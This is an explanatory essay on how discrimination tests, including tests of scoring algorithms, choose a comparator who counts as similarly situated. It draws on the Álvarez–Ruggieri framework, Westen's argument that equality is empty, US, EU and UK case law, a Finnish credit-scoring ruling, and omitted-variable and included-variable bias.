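# The comparator problem in testing algorithms for discrimination: choosing who counts as similarly situated

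## What a comparator is and why the choice decides the result

Discrimination testing means gathering evidence on whether a decision-maker treats people worse because of a trait such as race or sex. The decision-maker may be a loan officer, a hiring committee or software that scores applications. In almost every test, the tester compares a person who may have suffered discrimination with a similar person who lacks the trait, and checks whether the second person does better. No two applicants are identical, so someone has to decide which differences count, and the same refusal can look discriminatory or innocent depending on that decision.

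### The terms

The complainant is the person whose treatment is being tested. The comparator is a real or hypothetical person outside the protected group whose outcome the tester compares with the complainant's. The two are similarly situated if they are alike in the respects that matter to the decision, so that different treatment needs an explanation. A protected characteristic (A) is a trait, such as race or sex, that the law forbids as a basis for certain decisions. A person's features (X) are the other recorded facts about them, such as income or a test score, and Y is the decision.

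Direct discrimination is worse treatment on the ground of a protected characteristic. The European Union's directive on racial equality defines it by comparison with how another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that a claimant who can find no real comparator may construct a hypothetical one. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits, which excludes a large majority of women without mentioning sex. The closest US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact, but disparate treatment requires discriminatory intent and direct discrimination in EU law does not.

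Some accounts of discrimination need no comparison with other people. Simons (2020), replying to the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, describes a noncomparative conception of injustice, under which a person can be wronged no matter how others fare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry gives the example of a manager who, in a workplace with no men, fires a woman because she is a woman. Even there, one can ask how she would have fared as a man, which reintroduces a hypothetical comparator.

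### The two steps of a test

Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, describe a setup that they find in all the tools for testing discrimination. The tester first derives a comparator and then compares outcomes. Suppose the complainant *i* has features $x_i$ and protected characteristic $a_i$. A comparator *i′* is then any profile, real or fictitious, that satisfies

$$d(x_i, x_{i'}) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad a_i \ne a_{i'}$$

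Here *d* is a distance function, which turns the differences between two people's features into one number that is small when the people are similar. The threshold *ε* is the largest distance that the tester still counts as similar. Ideally the distance is zero, and the comparator has exactly the complainant's features but a different protected characteristic. This is called the all-else-equal comparator and is the standard one in the field. Álvarez and Ruggieri also define an adjusted comparator, whose features the tester changes to remove the effect of the protected characteristic on them. They recommend no particular *d*. They note that in job screening it might be a weighting of the candidates' skills, and that the people with a stake in the hiring would have to agree on the weights.

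The second step is a subtraction. If Y = 1 means approval,

$$\delta = P(Y{=}1 \mid x_{i'}, a_{i'}) - P(Y{=}1 \mid x_i, a_i)$$

So *δ* is the comparator's chance of approval minus the complainant's. The difference between two individual results is not a substitute. Álvarez and Ruggieri compare estimating it to checking whether a coin is fair, which takes more than one throw. A loan officer who approved one man and refused one woman may have been tired, or may have decided close calls more or less at random. To estimate the two probabilities, the tester needs several decisions about people near each profile, or strong assumptions about how the decision-maker behaves.

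A positive *δ* is only *prima facie* evidence of discrimination in law. It is enough to shift the burden of proof to the decision-maker, who may be able to justify the difference. The second step depends entirely on the first, because the choice of the comparator *i′* determines which probability goes on the left of the minus sign.

### An invented example: Anna, Ben and Carl

In this invented example, a bank adds an applicant's income in thousands to twice their years in their current job, and approves the loan if the total is at least 50.

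| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Years in current job | Total | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 38 | 4 | 46 | Refusal |
| Ben | 38 | 4 | 46 | Refusal |
| Carl | 38 | 8 | 54 | Approval |

Anna complains of sex discrimination. If Ben is her comparator, she has no case, because the bank's formula involves no chance, so both probabilities are 0 and *δ* is 0. If Carl is her comparator, *δ* is 1, its maximum.

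The two testers agree on what the bank did but disagree on whether time in the job should count when choosing a comparator. Whoever picks Ben holds that a lender may fairly weigh it, so a man with twice Anna's time is not in her situation. Whoever picks Carl denies this, perhaps because women more often interrupt their careers to care for children. Álvarez and Ruggieri give a similar example about tenure. Clara, a mother with 12 publications, is denied tenure at a university that counts only publications. Mike, who also has 12, is denied it too, while Vincent, who has 18, gets it. If motherhood reduced the number of papers Clara published, the right comparator could be Mike or Vincent. Álvarez and Ruggieri do not think the choice is easy, and they decline to say which man is right.

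Carl's case also shows why the second step needs probabilities. A tester who requires a match on income alone has no reason to choose Carl over Ben, since both men earn 38. The tester should instead use the approval rate among all the men who earn 38. If Ben and Carl are the only two, that rate and *δ* are both one half. The result also depends on the threshold for a close enough match. A man with Anna's income and six years in his job would total exactly 50 and get the loan. A tester who accepts a gap of two years could use him as the comparator and find evidence of discrimination, even though the formula has no term for sex.

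Across the whole pool of applicants, the bank approves 90 of 200 women (45%) and 120 of 200 men (60%). If a tester compares each of the 110 refused women with a man who has the same income and years in the job, *δ* is always 0, because the same inputs always give the same total. The gap of 15 percentage points must therefore come from differences between the women's and the men's incomes and job histories. Exact matching removes those differences before the comparison starts, which is sensible when testing for direct discrimination but a serious defect if the tester suspects that the requirement of years in the job is itself discriminatory.

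Álvarez and Ruggieri measured how much the choice of comparator can change a result, using the records of 21,790 applicants to US law schools. They applied their own admission rule, which used only grades and a test score. For each non-white applicant, they compared the rejection rate among the 50 most similar non-white applicants with the rate among the 50 most similar white applicants. This flagged 61 possible cases of discrimination among roughly 3,500 people. They then chose the white applicants most similar to an adjusted profile instead. This profile had the grades and score that a causal model (a set of equations stating which characteristics affect which others) predicted for the applicant had he or she been white. The count rose to 337, although the applicants and the admission rule were the same. Even the 61 cases arose partly because the matches were inexact, since a rule that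 ignores race gives the same decision to applicants with identical grades and scores.

For sex the two counts were much closer, 229 and 253 among about 9,500 women. With neighbourhoods of 25 people, the adjusted comparator produced slightly fewer cases than the standard one, 106 against 117. So the choice does not always matter much, but it does where the model links the protected characteristic strongly to the features, as this one did for race.

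Changing the comparator can also change whether discrimination counts as direct or indirect. Weerts and colleagues discuss employers' bans on religious dress. If a court compares religious employees with non-religious ones, the ban leaves many religious employees unaffected, which seems to exclude direct discrimination. If it compares employees whose religion requires such dress with everyone else, the whole burden falls on one well-defined group. An employer can justify indirect discrimination far more easily than direct discrimination, so the court's choice of comparison can greatly affect whether the employer can defend the ban.

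### Westen's argument that equality is empty

The use of comparators rests on the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Plato's *Laws* and Aristotle's *Politics*. In a 1982 article, *The Empty Idea of Equality*, the American law professor Peter Westen argued that the maxim has lasted so long because it has no content.

Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, sets out the steps of Westen's argument. In the maxim that people who are alike should be treated alike, "people who are alike" has to mean people who are alike in the respects that morally matter. No two people are alike in every respect, so the maxim would apply to nobody if it meant that, and it would demand the same treatment for everybody if it meant alike in some respect, because any two people are. We cannot observe which respects matter. That follows from a standard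 that says how people with certain traits ought to be treated, and once we have the standard, the maxim only repeats that the people covered by the standard should get what it prescribes. Westen concluded that equality is circular, and that lawyers and moralists would do better to argue about the standards directly.

Anna's case fits the argument closely. No man is like her in every respect, though every man in the pool is like her in having applied to this bank. To choose between Ben and Carl as her comparator, the tester needs a view about what a lender may weigh. If only income and years in the job are fair criteria, then the bank should refuse Anna and Ben and lend to Carl, and the tester can reach that conclusion without appealing to equality.

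Cohen (1985), in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, concludes that nothing in the principle of equality determines whether two people are "similarly situated", the phrase that American courts use. Westen later applied the argument to indirect discrimination, and *The Substance of Equality* (Waldron 1991) quotes the passage with approval. On this reading, a person who complains that a height rule excludes women is saying that height is an unjust measure of how some applicants ought to be treated. Likewise, the complaint about the bank's 15-point gap is really a complaint about counting years in the job.

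### The replies

Westen's article drew replies almost at once. Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, answered that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient *by itself*. He argued that no other principle establishes that differences in treatment matter at all. D'Amato (1983), in *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?*, offered a single hypothetical case as a counterexample, arguing that one is enough to refute so absolute a thesis. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, held his position and argued that the emptiness lies in the very meaning of the word. The disagreement between Westen and Chemerinsky makes little difference to someone building a test, because even if equality is only insufficient by itself, the standard of likeness still has to come from somewhere else.

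Burton raised a different objection, that rules depend on judgments of likeness just as equality does. Suppose a protester hangs the governor in effigy. The wording of the rule protecting freedom of speech does not settle whether this is speech, so a court has to ask whether the act is more like a public speech against the governor or more like an assault. If needing such judgments makes equality empty, then rules are empty too, and Westen's method proves too much. The objection seems sound, and it means a tester cannot avoid the comparator problem by matching on the bank's own stated criteria, because those need interpreting too. To apply "years in the current job", for example, the tester must decide whether a year of parental leave counts.

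Waldron's reply does more to narrow the choice. He grants that in many disputes the word "equality" hides a disagreement over standards, then asks how to choose between them. His example is the distribution of gas masks in Israel during Iraqi missile attacks, when there were too few for everyone in Israel and the occupied territories. The government gave priority to citizens, but it could have put rescue workers first, or people with no sealed room to shelter in. Officials could apply any of these rules evenly, so even application gives no reason to prefer one. But a rule that favours rescue workers offers something to people without masks, who may need rescuing, and a rule that favours the most exposed brings everyone closer to the same level of risk, while priority for citizens offers non-citizens nothing. Waldron concludes that a deeper idea of equality, equal concern for everyone's interests,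 rules out putting citizens first, though he admits that it does not decide between the other two rules.

If Waldron is right, there can be reasons to prefer Ben or Carl as the comparator, and some matching sets (lists of the features on which complainant and comparator must agree) are worse than others. A lender who defends the weight on years in the job has to give a justification that considers the interests of the women it excludes. That justification is still an argument about lending and work, and a tester cannot derive it from the maxim. Johnson and Jordan (2025) do not solve this problem in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*. They formalized the maxim and found that, contrary to Westen, it is not vacuous. They object that, taken strictly, it decides far more cases than anyone would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject.

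A recent argument by the philosopher Hu, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that a causal test, such as asking whether the bank would have refused Anna had she been a man, is circular too. If a manager fires a woman for rejecting his sexual advances, we can ask whether he would have fired her had she been a man. The answer is yes if we hold fixed his attraction to the employee, and no if we hold fixed his attraction only to women, because then he would have made no advances. To choose which to hold fixed, we must already have decided whether mistreatment that comes from sexual attraction is mistreatment because of sex.

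### What a neutral measurement could mean

Álvarez and Ruggieri apply Westen's argument to software. Every testing tool contains some *d*, whether or not its makers chose it deliberately, and every *d* is a normative statement about who resembles whom. They conclude that none of these tools "can be sold as unbiased in practice". They still prefer a formula to arguing each case in words, because a test may need too many comparators for anyone to argue for each one. But they grant that the mathematics may give a false sense of objectivity.

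A tester who sets the threshold *ε* must also judge which differences are small enough to ignore for the purpose of the test. Waldron, explaining Westen, points out that two objects weighing 15.71 and 16.01 ounces are unequal on a laboratory balance but equal on a grocer's scale, and that which instrument to use depends on why they are being weighed.

The measurements are still not arbitrary. Once *d*, *ε* and the estimation method are fixed, two testers with the same records should get the same *δ*, and they can be right or wrong about it. Anyone with the records can check the claim that the bank treats women the same as men with equal income and equal time in the job. Saying that the bank does not discriminate adds the judgment that time in the job is a fair thing to match on, which has to be defended on other grounds.

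## The comparator that courts ask for

For decades, courts have had to decide how similar two people must be before a difference in their treatment looks suspicious. In the United States, a complainant without direct proof of bias usually has to name a comparator, a real person who was treated better. The federal appeals courts disagree about how similar that person must be and what happens if no one qualifies. The European Union and the United Kingdom also allow comparison with a hypothetical person.

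### The four elements of McDonnell Douglas

Employers rarely admit to bias, so most American complainants rely on circumstantial evidence. The Supreme Court set out an order of proof for such cases in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Judges mostly apply it at summary judgment, the stage before trial at which a judge can end a case because no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Judge Newsom (2019), in *Lewis v. City of Union City*, lists what an employee must show first:

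1. She belongs to a protected class.
2. Her employer took some adverse action against her, such as dismissing her.
3. She was qualified for the job.
4. Her employer treated "similarly situated" employees outside her class more favourably.

If she shows all four, the court presumes intentional discrimination, and the employer must offer a legitimate reason for what it did. An employer that offers none loses without a trial. If it offers one, the presumption ends, and she must show that the reason is a pretext, a cover for the real reason.

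The comparator comes in at the fourth element, which was looser in 1973. The complainant in *McDonnell Douglas* had been turned down for a job. He had to show only that the job stayed open and that the employer kept looking for people with his qualifications, so he did not need to identify a particular rival. Someone who complains of dismissal or discipline more often has to find a colleague who did much the same thing and was punished less severely.

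All this concerns claims of intentional discrimination against an individual. People who challenge a neutral tool for its effect on a whole group, as Derek Mobley did in his suit over Workday's applicant-screening software, instead compare the success rates of groups.

### "All material respects": the Lewis case

Jacqueline Lewis, an African-American police detective in Union City, Georgia, had a heart attack in 2009. The next year her chief ordered all officers to carry Tasers and to take a five-second shock from one in training. Her doctor advised against using a Taser or pepper spray on or near her. The chief decided she could not do her job and put her on unpaid leave. When her accrued paid leave ran out and she had not completed the paperwork for medical leave, the city dismissed her for unapproved absence. She sued for race and sex discrimination and named two white male officers as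 comparators.

| Officer | Reason for leave | Policy the city applied | Length of leave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis (2010) | Doctor's advice against Taser and pepper spray | General personnel policy | 21 days | Dismissed |
| Heard (2013) | Failed an agility test | Fitness policy, 90 days to improve | 449 days | Dismissed |
| McClure (2014) | Failed a balance test | Fitness policy, 90 days to improve | Up to 90 days | Passed a retest and returned |

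The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, had until then used two standards for comparators, "nearly identical" and "same or similar", sometimes both in one case. "It's a mess," Newsom wrote for the majority. Twelve judges sat together to choose a single standard. Lewis proposed one that the Seventh Circuit had used, under which a comparator counts unless the differences are so large that the comparison is useless. The majority thought this too loose, because a comparison can be of some use without ruling out any of the ordinary reasons for a dismissal. The city wanted "nearly identical", which the majority thought too strict, or at least likely to make judges demand someone identical to the complainant. The majority chose "similarly situated in all material respects".

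Under Newsom's guideposts, a valid comparator will ordinarily have engaged in the same basic conduct as the complainant, under the same policy and with a similar work or disciplinary history, and usually under the same supervisor. The two need not share a job title, and small differences in their duties do not matter. The test is whether an employer could reasonably tell the two cases apart.

By that standard, nine of the judges rejected both of Lewis's comparators. The city had put the men on leave years later and under a different policy. Training might also cure their problems, whereas Lewis's doctor had called her heart condition chronic. Judge Rosenbaum, dissenting with two colleagues, agreed with the majority's wording of the standard but thought both men met it, because the city had considered all three officers physically unfit for patrol and had put them on leave for that reason.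 She thought the differences the majority relied on were too small to rule out the comparison.

Twelve judges agreed on a formula and then split nine to three on how to apply it. The word "material" does not settle which differences matter, and Westen said the same of the word "alike." If the guidepost about policies requires a comparator to come under the same written rule, an employer that rewrites its rules between two dismissals makes the two employees harder to compare, whatever its motive. The fitness policy, for example, did not exist until two years after the city dismissed Lewis.

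### When to require a close match

Lewis also asked the court to leave the close comparison until the last stage, after the employer has given its reason, but Newsom refused. He defined discrimination as treating like cases differently, so without a comparison at the start there would be no sign of it. Every qualified minority employee who loses her job satisfies the first three elements, even if she was fired for constant lateness or for swearing at customers. If those elements were enough, the employer would in effect have to disprove discrimination, which the Supreme Court does not allow. He added that a looser test would draw judges into staffing decisions and leave almost no role for summary judgment.

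Rosenbaum proposed that courts require a rough similarity between the complainant and her comparator at the start of a case, and a close match only at the end. If a judge requires a close match from the beginning, she argued, the employer's reasons become part of the definition of the comparator, and the complainant loses before she can show that those reasons were not the real ones.

The same disagreement arises in testing software. Suppose a court applied the *McDonnell Douglas* steps to Anna's loan in the invented example. If it requires comparators to match Anna on years in the current job from the start, Carl is excluded, Ben remains, and Anna's claim ends there. If it first asks only for roughly similar applicants, Carl may qualify, and the bank has to explain why it approved him and refused her. It can easily do so by producing its formula, so Anna probably loses a claim of *intentional*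 discrimination either way. But under the second approach somebody examines the formula, which matters much more where the lender's stated reason is false, or where a loan officer applies the rule to women and waives it for men.

Rosenbaum seems to have the stronger argument when the comparison is meant to uncover a hidden reason. But Newsom's worry is real, because a screening test that flags a woman's loan refusal whenever a vaguely similar man got a loan will flag many decisions that weren't discriminatory.

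### "Nearly identical circumstances": the Bravo case

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has kept the stricter wording. The Dallas school district fired Joe Bravo, a teacher, after six students complained that he had made racially insensitive remarks in class. He sued, alleging discrimination based on his Mexican-American ancestry. In *Bravo v. Dallas Independent School District*, Judge Graves (2026) wrote that such an employee must show that the employer treated others better "under nearly identical circumstances". Bravo had offered no evidence of a similarly situated colleague, and the court upheld summary judgment against him without considering his other arguments.

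Bravo conceded that the Fifth Circuit's earlier decisions required a comparator, but he relied on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had passed her over in favour of gay colleagues. The Sixth Circuit required people from majority groups to produce extra evidence before it would presume discrimination against them. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement and warned lower courts against "inflexible formulations of the prima facie standard". Bravo argued that a compulsory comparator was such a formulation.

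Graves disagreed, mainly on grounds of precedent. A Fifth Circuit panel can depart from an earlier panel's decision only if the Supreme Court has unequivocally overruled it. *Ames* concerned a rule that put a heavier burden on some groups than on others, whereas the comparator requirement applies to everyone. Graves added that the court's approach was already flexible, citing an earlier decision that the review of comparators "cannot be too rigid".

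*Bravo* confirms that the Fifth Circuit requires a comparator, but it does not show how similar a "nearly identical" comparator must be, because Bravo had nobody to put forward. A judge who heeds the warning against rigidity might accept the same people under this wording as under "all material respects", while one who reads the words literally will accept far fewer.

### If no comparator qualifies

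The two courts differ more in how they treat a complainant who fails to establish the fourth element. In the Fifth Circuit, on the reading in *Bravo*, her claim ends there, while in the Eleventh Circuit she loses the presumption of discrimination but may still win.

The leading decision for the second view is *Tynes v. Florida Department of Juvenile Justice* (2023). A jury had found for Tynes, and the department argued on appeal that her comparators were not similar enough to her. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the verdict. It reasoned that the *McDonnell Douglas* steps are a tool for organizing evidence and do not define discrimination, so comparators who fail the *Lewis* test may still help to prove the claim. Newsom, who had written *Lewis*, doubted in a separate opinion that the framework helps courts at all. Even in *Lewis*, the court had noted in passing that an employee could instead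 offer direct evidence of bias, or what judges call a "convincing mosaic" of circumstantial evidence.

Judge Tjoflat (2026) gives an example in *Johnson v. Miami-Dade County*. Harrius Johnson, an African-American police officer, had one formal counselling record and four disciplinary reports in two and a half years when his department dismissed him, partly for insubordination. He named ten colleagues whom the department had treated better. Five had no counselling records or disciplinary reports. The one with the worst history had one counselling record and two disciplinary reports, for conduct such as falsifying his hours and switching off his GPS device. None of the ten was similarly situated in all material respects, so Johnson got no presumption of discrimination.

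Tjoflat still considered the ten colleagues as evidence. He explained that the strict standard applies only when an employee tries to establish the presumption. After that, a judge looks at the whole record, and differences between the employee and his comparators affect only how much weight the comparison deserves. Johnson lost because the ten loose comparisons were his only evidence, and they were not enough by themselves.

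A petition to the Supreme Court from a Fifth Circuit case suggests the kind of evidence that a stricter court may leave out. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (March 2026), Aikens argued for Charles Faulk, a Black factory worker dismissed by the building-materials company Owens Corning. By her account, coworkers testified that Faulk's supervisor wrote up Black workers more often than others, and the supervisor's Facebook page displayed a Confederate flag. After the dismissal, another employee texted the supervisor "WHITE POWER", and he replied that he was not a racist. The Fifth Circuit held that this was "not enough" without a sufficiently similar colleague. Aikens is an advocate and tells one side, but Tjoflat's approach would let a judge weigh the kind of evidence she lists together with imperfect comparators.

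Some judges of the Fifth Circuit have objected too. Graves cites *Tynes* as contrary authority, along with separate opinions by his colleagues Elrod, Costa and Oldham. Chief Judge Elrod wrote in January 2026 that the circuit's reading of *McDonnell Douglas* is "foreign to both Title VII and Rule 56". Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination, and Rule 56 governs summary judgment. She objects that the reading leads courts to overlook other ways an employee could prove a claim.

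The Supreme Court has declined several chances to resolve this. By November 2026, it had left the Fifth Circuit's decision against Bravo in place (Law360, *Justices Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit*). In December 2025, it refused to hear a case about whether employees without direct evidence must go through the *McDonnell Douglas* steps (SCOTUSblog, *Huber v. Westar Foods, Inc*). A month later, it turned down a request to overrule the framework (JD Supra, *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*). Two more petitions with the same aim were before the justices in September 2026 (Law360, *Justices Get Chance To Tackle Growing Criticism Of Bias Test*). Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have both criticized the framework. A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits, so for now the answer depends on the state where the employee works.

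### Comparators who need not exist

The phrase "would be treated in a comparable situation" in the EU's definition of direct discrimination lets a complainant rely on a hypothetical comparator. So does section 13 of the UK's Equality Act 2010, under which a person discriminates by treating someone less favourably, because of a protected characteristic, than he "treats or would treat others". Section 23 requires that there be "no material difference between the circumstances relating to each case".

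That is very close to the standard in *Lewis*, and a real colleague can fail the British test just as Heard and McClure failed the American one. In *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003), decided under earlier legislation with similar wording, a female chief inspector complained that her superior had stopped her from carrying out staff appraisals. Two male chief inspectors still carried them out, but the House of Lords did not accept the men as true comparators because junior officers had complained about her appraisals and not about theirs.

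A British tribunal, however, can then ask how the employer would have treated a man who *had* attracted such complaints. It has to infer the answer from the available evidence, including how the employer treated real people whose circumstances were only partly similar. Shamoon lost on this question too, because she lacked evidence that a man would have been treated better. Lord Nicholls suggested that tribunals might sometimes avoid "arid and confusing disputes" about comparators by first asking why the employer had acted as it did. Once the tribunal knows the reason, it usually knows how the hypothetical man would have been treated.

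A hypothetical comparator removes the need to find a real person, but someone still has to decide what the imagined person is like. Lisa Grant worked for a British railway company that gave travel concessions to employees' partners of the opposite sex. It refused them for her female partner, although the man who previously held her job had received them for his. In *Grant v South-West Trains* (1998), the European Court of Justice compared her with a man who had a male partner. The company would have refused him as well, so the court found no sex discrimination. Had it compared her with a man who had a female partner, it would have found a clear difference in treatment. The legal text in 1998 did not specify which of these men was the right comparator. The EU later outlawed discrimination at work on grounds of sexual orientation.

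The same court has since given a partial answer to what makes situations comparable. Frédéric Hay, an employee of a French bank, had entered a civil partnership with a man when same-sex couples in France could not marry. The bank refused him the days of leave and the bonus it gave employees who married. In *Hay v Crédit agricole* (2013), the court ruled that the two situations need not be identical, and that judges should compare them in light of the particular benefit. The leave and bonus marked a couple's formal commitment, which civil partners had also made. This approach derives the matching set from the purpose of the benefit, while the guideposts in *Lewis* depend heavily on the employer's own policies. A tester who followed *Hay* in Anna's case would ask whether years in the current job bear on the purpose of a loan decision, which is presumably to judge how likely the borrower is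 to repay. The bank's use of that factor would not be enough to include it in the matching set.

### A credit score before the Finnish tribunal

In 2015 a man in Finland applied online for credit to buy building materials. The finance company Svea Ekonomi's automated system refused him on the basis of a statistical score, although he had no record of payment defaults. The country's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which dealt with it in March 2018.

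The company's system scored applicants on their sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence, among other things. It awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people who shared each trait. Men got fewer points than women, and native Finnish speakers got fewer than native speakers of Swedish, Finland's other national language. The man would have received the credit if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

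Those two imaginary applicants were his comparators. The scoring rules showed what a woman with the same age, address and clean record would have received, so nobody had to find a real one. Nobody had to argue about whether her income should match his either, because the company had not based the refusal on his income. The tribunal's main criticism was that the company had not assessed his own ability to pay and had instead judged him by the payment records of other people who shared his traits.

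The tribunal found direct discrimination based on a combination of sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence. It did not accept the statistical link between those traits and defaults as a justification. It prohibited the company from continuing the practice and set a fine of 100,000 euros, payable if the company disobeyed.

This case might have been harder in an American court that insisted on a real comparator, though the company's scoring rules could have served as direct evidence of the reason for the refusal. A hypothetical comparator is far more practical when software makes the decision than when a person does. A tribunal has to guess how a police superintendent would have treated a man, but anyone with access to a scoring formula can calculate the score it would have given a hypothetical applicant.

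The calculation decided the Finnish case because the formula included the traits. The bank in the invented example uses only income and years in the job, so if Anna were a man and everything else stayed the same, her total would still be 46. Comparing her with that hypothetical man shows no discrimination, and neither does comparing her with Ben. To get a different result, Anna would have to argue that the hypothetical man should have a longer work history than hers, an argument the Finnish applicant never needed to make.

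### The case against requiring a comparator

The American law professor Suzanne Goldberg made the fullest case against requiring a comparator in *Discrimination by Comparison* (2011). She argued that comparators began as one way of noticing discrimination, but courts have come to treat them almost as part of its definition. As a result, an employee who cannot identify a comparator loses even if her other evidence is strong.

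Many employees cannot find a comparator. A hospital has one chief pharmacist, so a court has nobody to compare her with. In a firm of six people, no two may do the same work or have ever broken the same rule. If all the cleaners in a building are immigrant women, none of them can point to a male cleaner, even if the employer treats them badly because they are women. Goldberg thought the problem was growing as people changed jobs more often and more of them did specialized work. In all these cases, the comparator is missing because of the makeup of the workforce, whatever the employer's motives. Someone testing an algorithm has the same problem when the records contain no man with a profile close to a given woman's.

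The requirement fits some kinds of discrimination especially badly. A Black woman may face a prejudice that affects neither Black men nor white women, and a court that compares her with either group may miss it. Other claims concern how someone expresses an identity, for example through hair or dress, and the employer may treat colleagues of the same race or sex well if they conform. Goldberg pointed out that American courts already decide harassment and stereotyping cases without comparators. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), partners at an accounting firm had advised Ann Hopkins, a candidate for partnership, to dress and talk more femininely. The Supreme Court could treat such remarks as evidence of sex discrimination without finding a man with the same record and an equally abrasive manner.

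Goldberg argues that judges still hold on to comparators because a comparison looks like observation. A judge seems to be reporting a fact when she says that two employees did the same thing and only one lost her job, but seems to be imposing a view of how society works when she infers bias from remarks and context. The split in *Lewis* supports Goldberg's suspicion that this apparent neutrality is partly an illusion.

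A 2025 article in the *Common Market Law Review* argued for equality analysis without a comparator, which has some precedent in EU law. Elisabeth Dekker was pregnant when she applied for a post at a Dutch youth training centre. The selection committee thought her the best candidate, but the centre turned her down because its insurer would not cover the cost of her maternity absence. Every candidate was a woman. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that this made no difference. Only women can be refused work because of pregnancy, so the refusal was direct sex discrimination, and the court did not need to compare her with a man absent for some other reason. The UK Parliament took a similar approach in the Equality Act 2010, which forbids "unfavourable" treatment because of pregnancy, whereas the Act's general definition of direct discrimination, in section 13, requires treatment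 "less favourable" than somebody else's.

*Dekker* is a clear case because the reason for the refusal was known and applied to one sex only. Most complainants know neither the reason nor whom else it affected. Newsom's argument is strongest in these cases, because some evidence has to rule out lateness, insubordination and other ordinary explanations, and a colleague who was just as late and kept her job does that well. But his argument establishes only that *some* evidence must rule them out, and a revealing remark, a false explanation or the text of a scoring rule can also do that.

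Even without a comparator, a court would have to choose a standard. To call a refusal unfavourable, it needs some idea of how the person should have been treated, and for a loan that means a view about who ought to get one. The Finnish tribunal took the view that a lender should judge applicants on their own finances. On that basis, it could have condemned the scoring system without imagining how a woman or a Swedish speaker would have been treated.

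## Deciding which characteristics must match

The matching set is the list of features on which the complainant and comparator must be alike. It reflects the tester's view about who ought to get a loan, because putting a feature on the list means accepting it as a reason for different treatment. If income is on the list, a refusal caused by low income will never count as a sign of discrimination, no matter how much less women earn than men.

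### The gap among people who match

Let Z stand for the features in the matching set. The conditional gap at a particular value *z* is the approval rate of the men with that value minus the approval rate of the women with it:

$$\Delta(z) = P(Y{=}1 \mid A{=}\text{man}, Z{=}z) - P(Y{=}1 \mid A{=}\text{woman}, Z{=}z)$$

If no characteristics have to match, the only gap is the overall one, which is 15 percentage points in the invented example. Sorting the same 400 applicants by time in their current job gives a different result.

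| Time in current job | Women approved | Men approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under five years | 30 of 120 (25%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 0 |
| Five years or more | 60 of 80 (75%) | 105 of 140 (75%) | 0 |
| Everyone | 90 of 200 (45%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 15 points |

Women and men in the same job-tenure group are approved at the same rate. The overall gap arises because 70% of the men but only 40% of the women have been in their jobs for five years or more, and applicants with that tenure have an approval rate 50 percentage points higher than the rest. Multiplying the 30-point difference in tenure by the 50-point difference in approval rates gives the full 15-point gap.

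Whether the discrimination has disappeared along with the gap depends on whether a lender may fairly consider tenure, as did the choice between Ben and Carl. If it may not, the table shows how the bank's rule harms women, since 60% of the women but only 30% of the men are in the row where three out of four applicants fail.

Matching on another feature can also reveal a gap. Suppose a different lender approves 20% of women and 30% of men with low credit scores, and 60% of women and 50% of men with high scores, with 100 people in each of the four groups. The overall approval rate is 40% for both sexes, so a tester who ignores credit scores finds no gap. A tester who matches on them finds that among people with low scores, women's approval rate is ten percentage points lower than men's. Averaging the gaps for low and high scores would hide this, because among people with high scores, women's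 rate is ten points higher.

### Too few features or too many

Omitted-variable bias occurs when the tester fails to match on a relevant characteristic that the decision-maker relied on and that differs between the groups. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give the example of a lender who considers payment history. If payment history is correlated with race but missing from the tester's records, a fair lender can look biased. They consider this problem the usual case, because testers can rarely measure everything that matters to a decision.

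The best-known illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley for autumn 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, however, there was a small bias in favour of women, who had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Qureshi (2016) treats department as an explanation for the overall gap and concludes that sex discrimination did not occur. That follows if the question is whether admissions committees preferred men, but not if it is why the university had so few places in the subjects that women chose, because the differences between departments would then need explaining.

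The opposite error is to match on too many characteristics, including one that carries the disadvantage. The American law professor Ian Ayres named this included-variable bias. His example, which Jung and colleagues quote, is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case in which the US Supreme Court established the doctrine of disparate impact. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which ruled out a large share of its Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. A statistician who compared Black and white candidates with the same schooling would probably find a smaller racial gap. But the employees were challenging the diploma rule itself, so matching on diplomas excludes the harm from the measurement.

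The choice of controls can greatly change the measured disparity in police searches. Jung and colleagues analysed 2.2 million stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups. The ratio fell to about 1.2 after controls for almost everything officers had recorded before the frisk, but was about 2 among people with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon. The first set of controls included "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but poorly predicted whether someone was armed.

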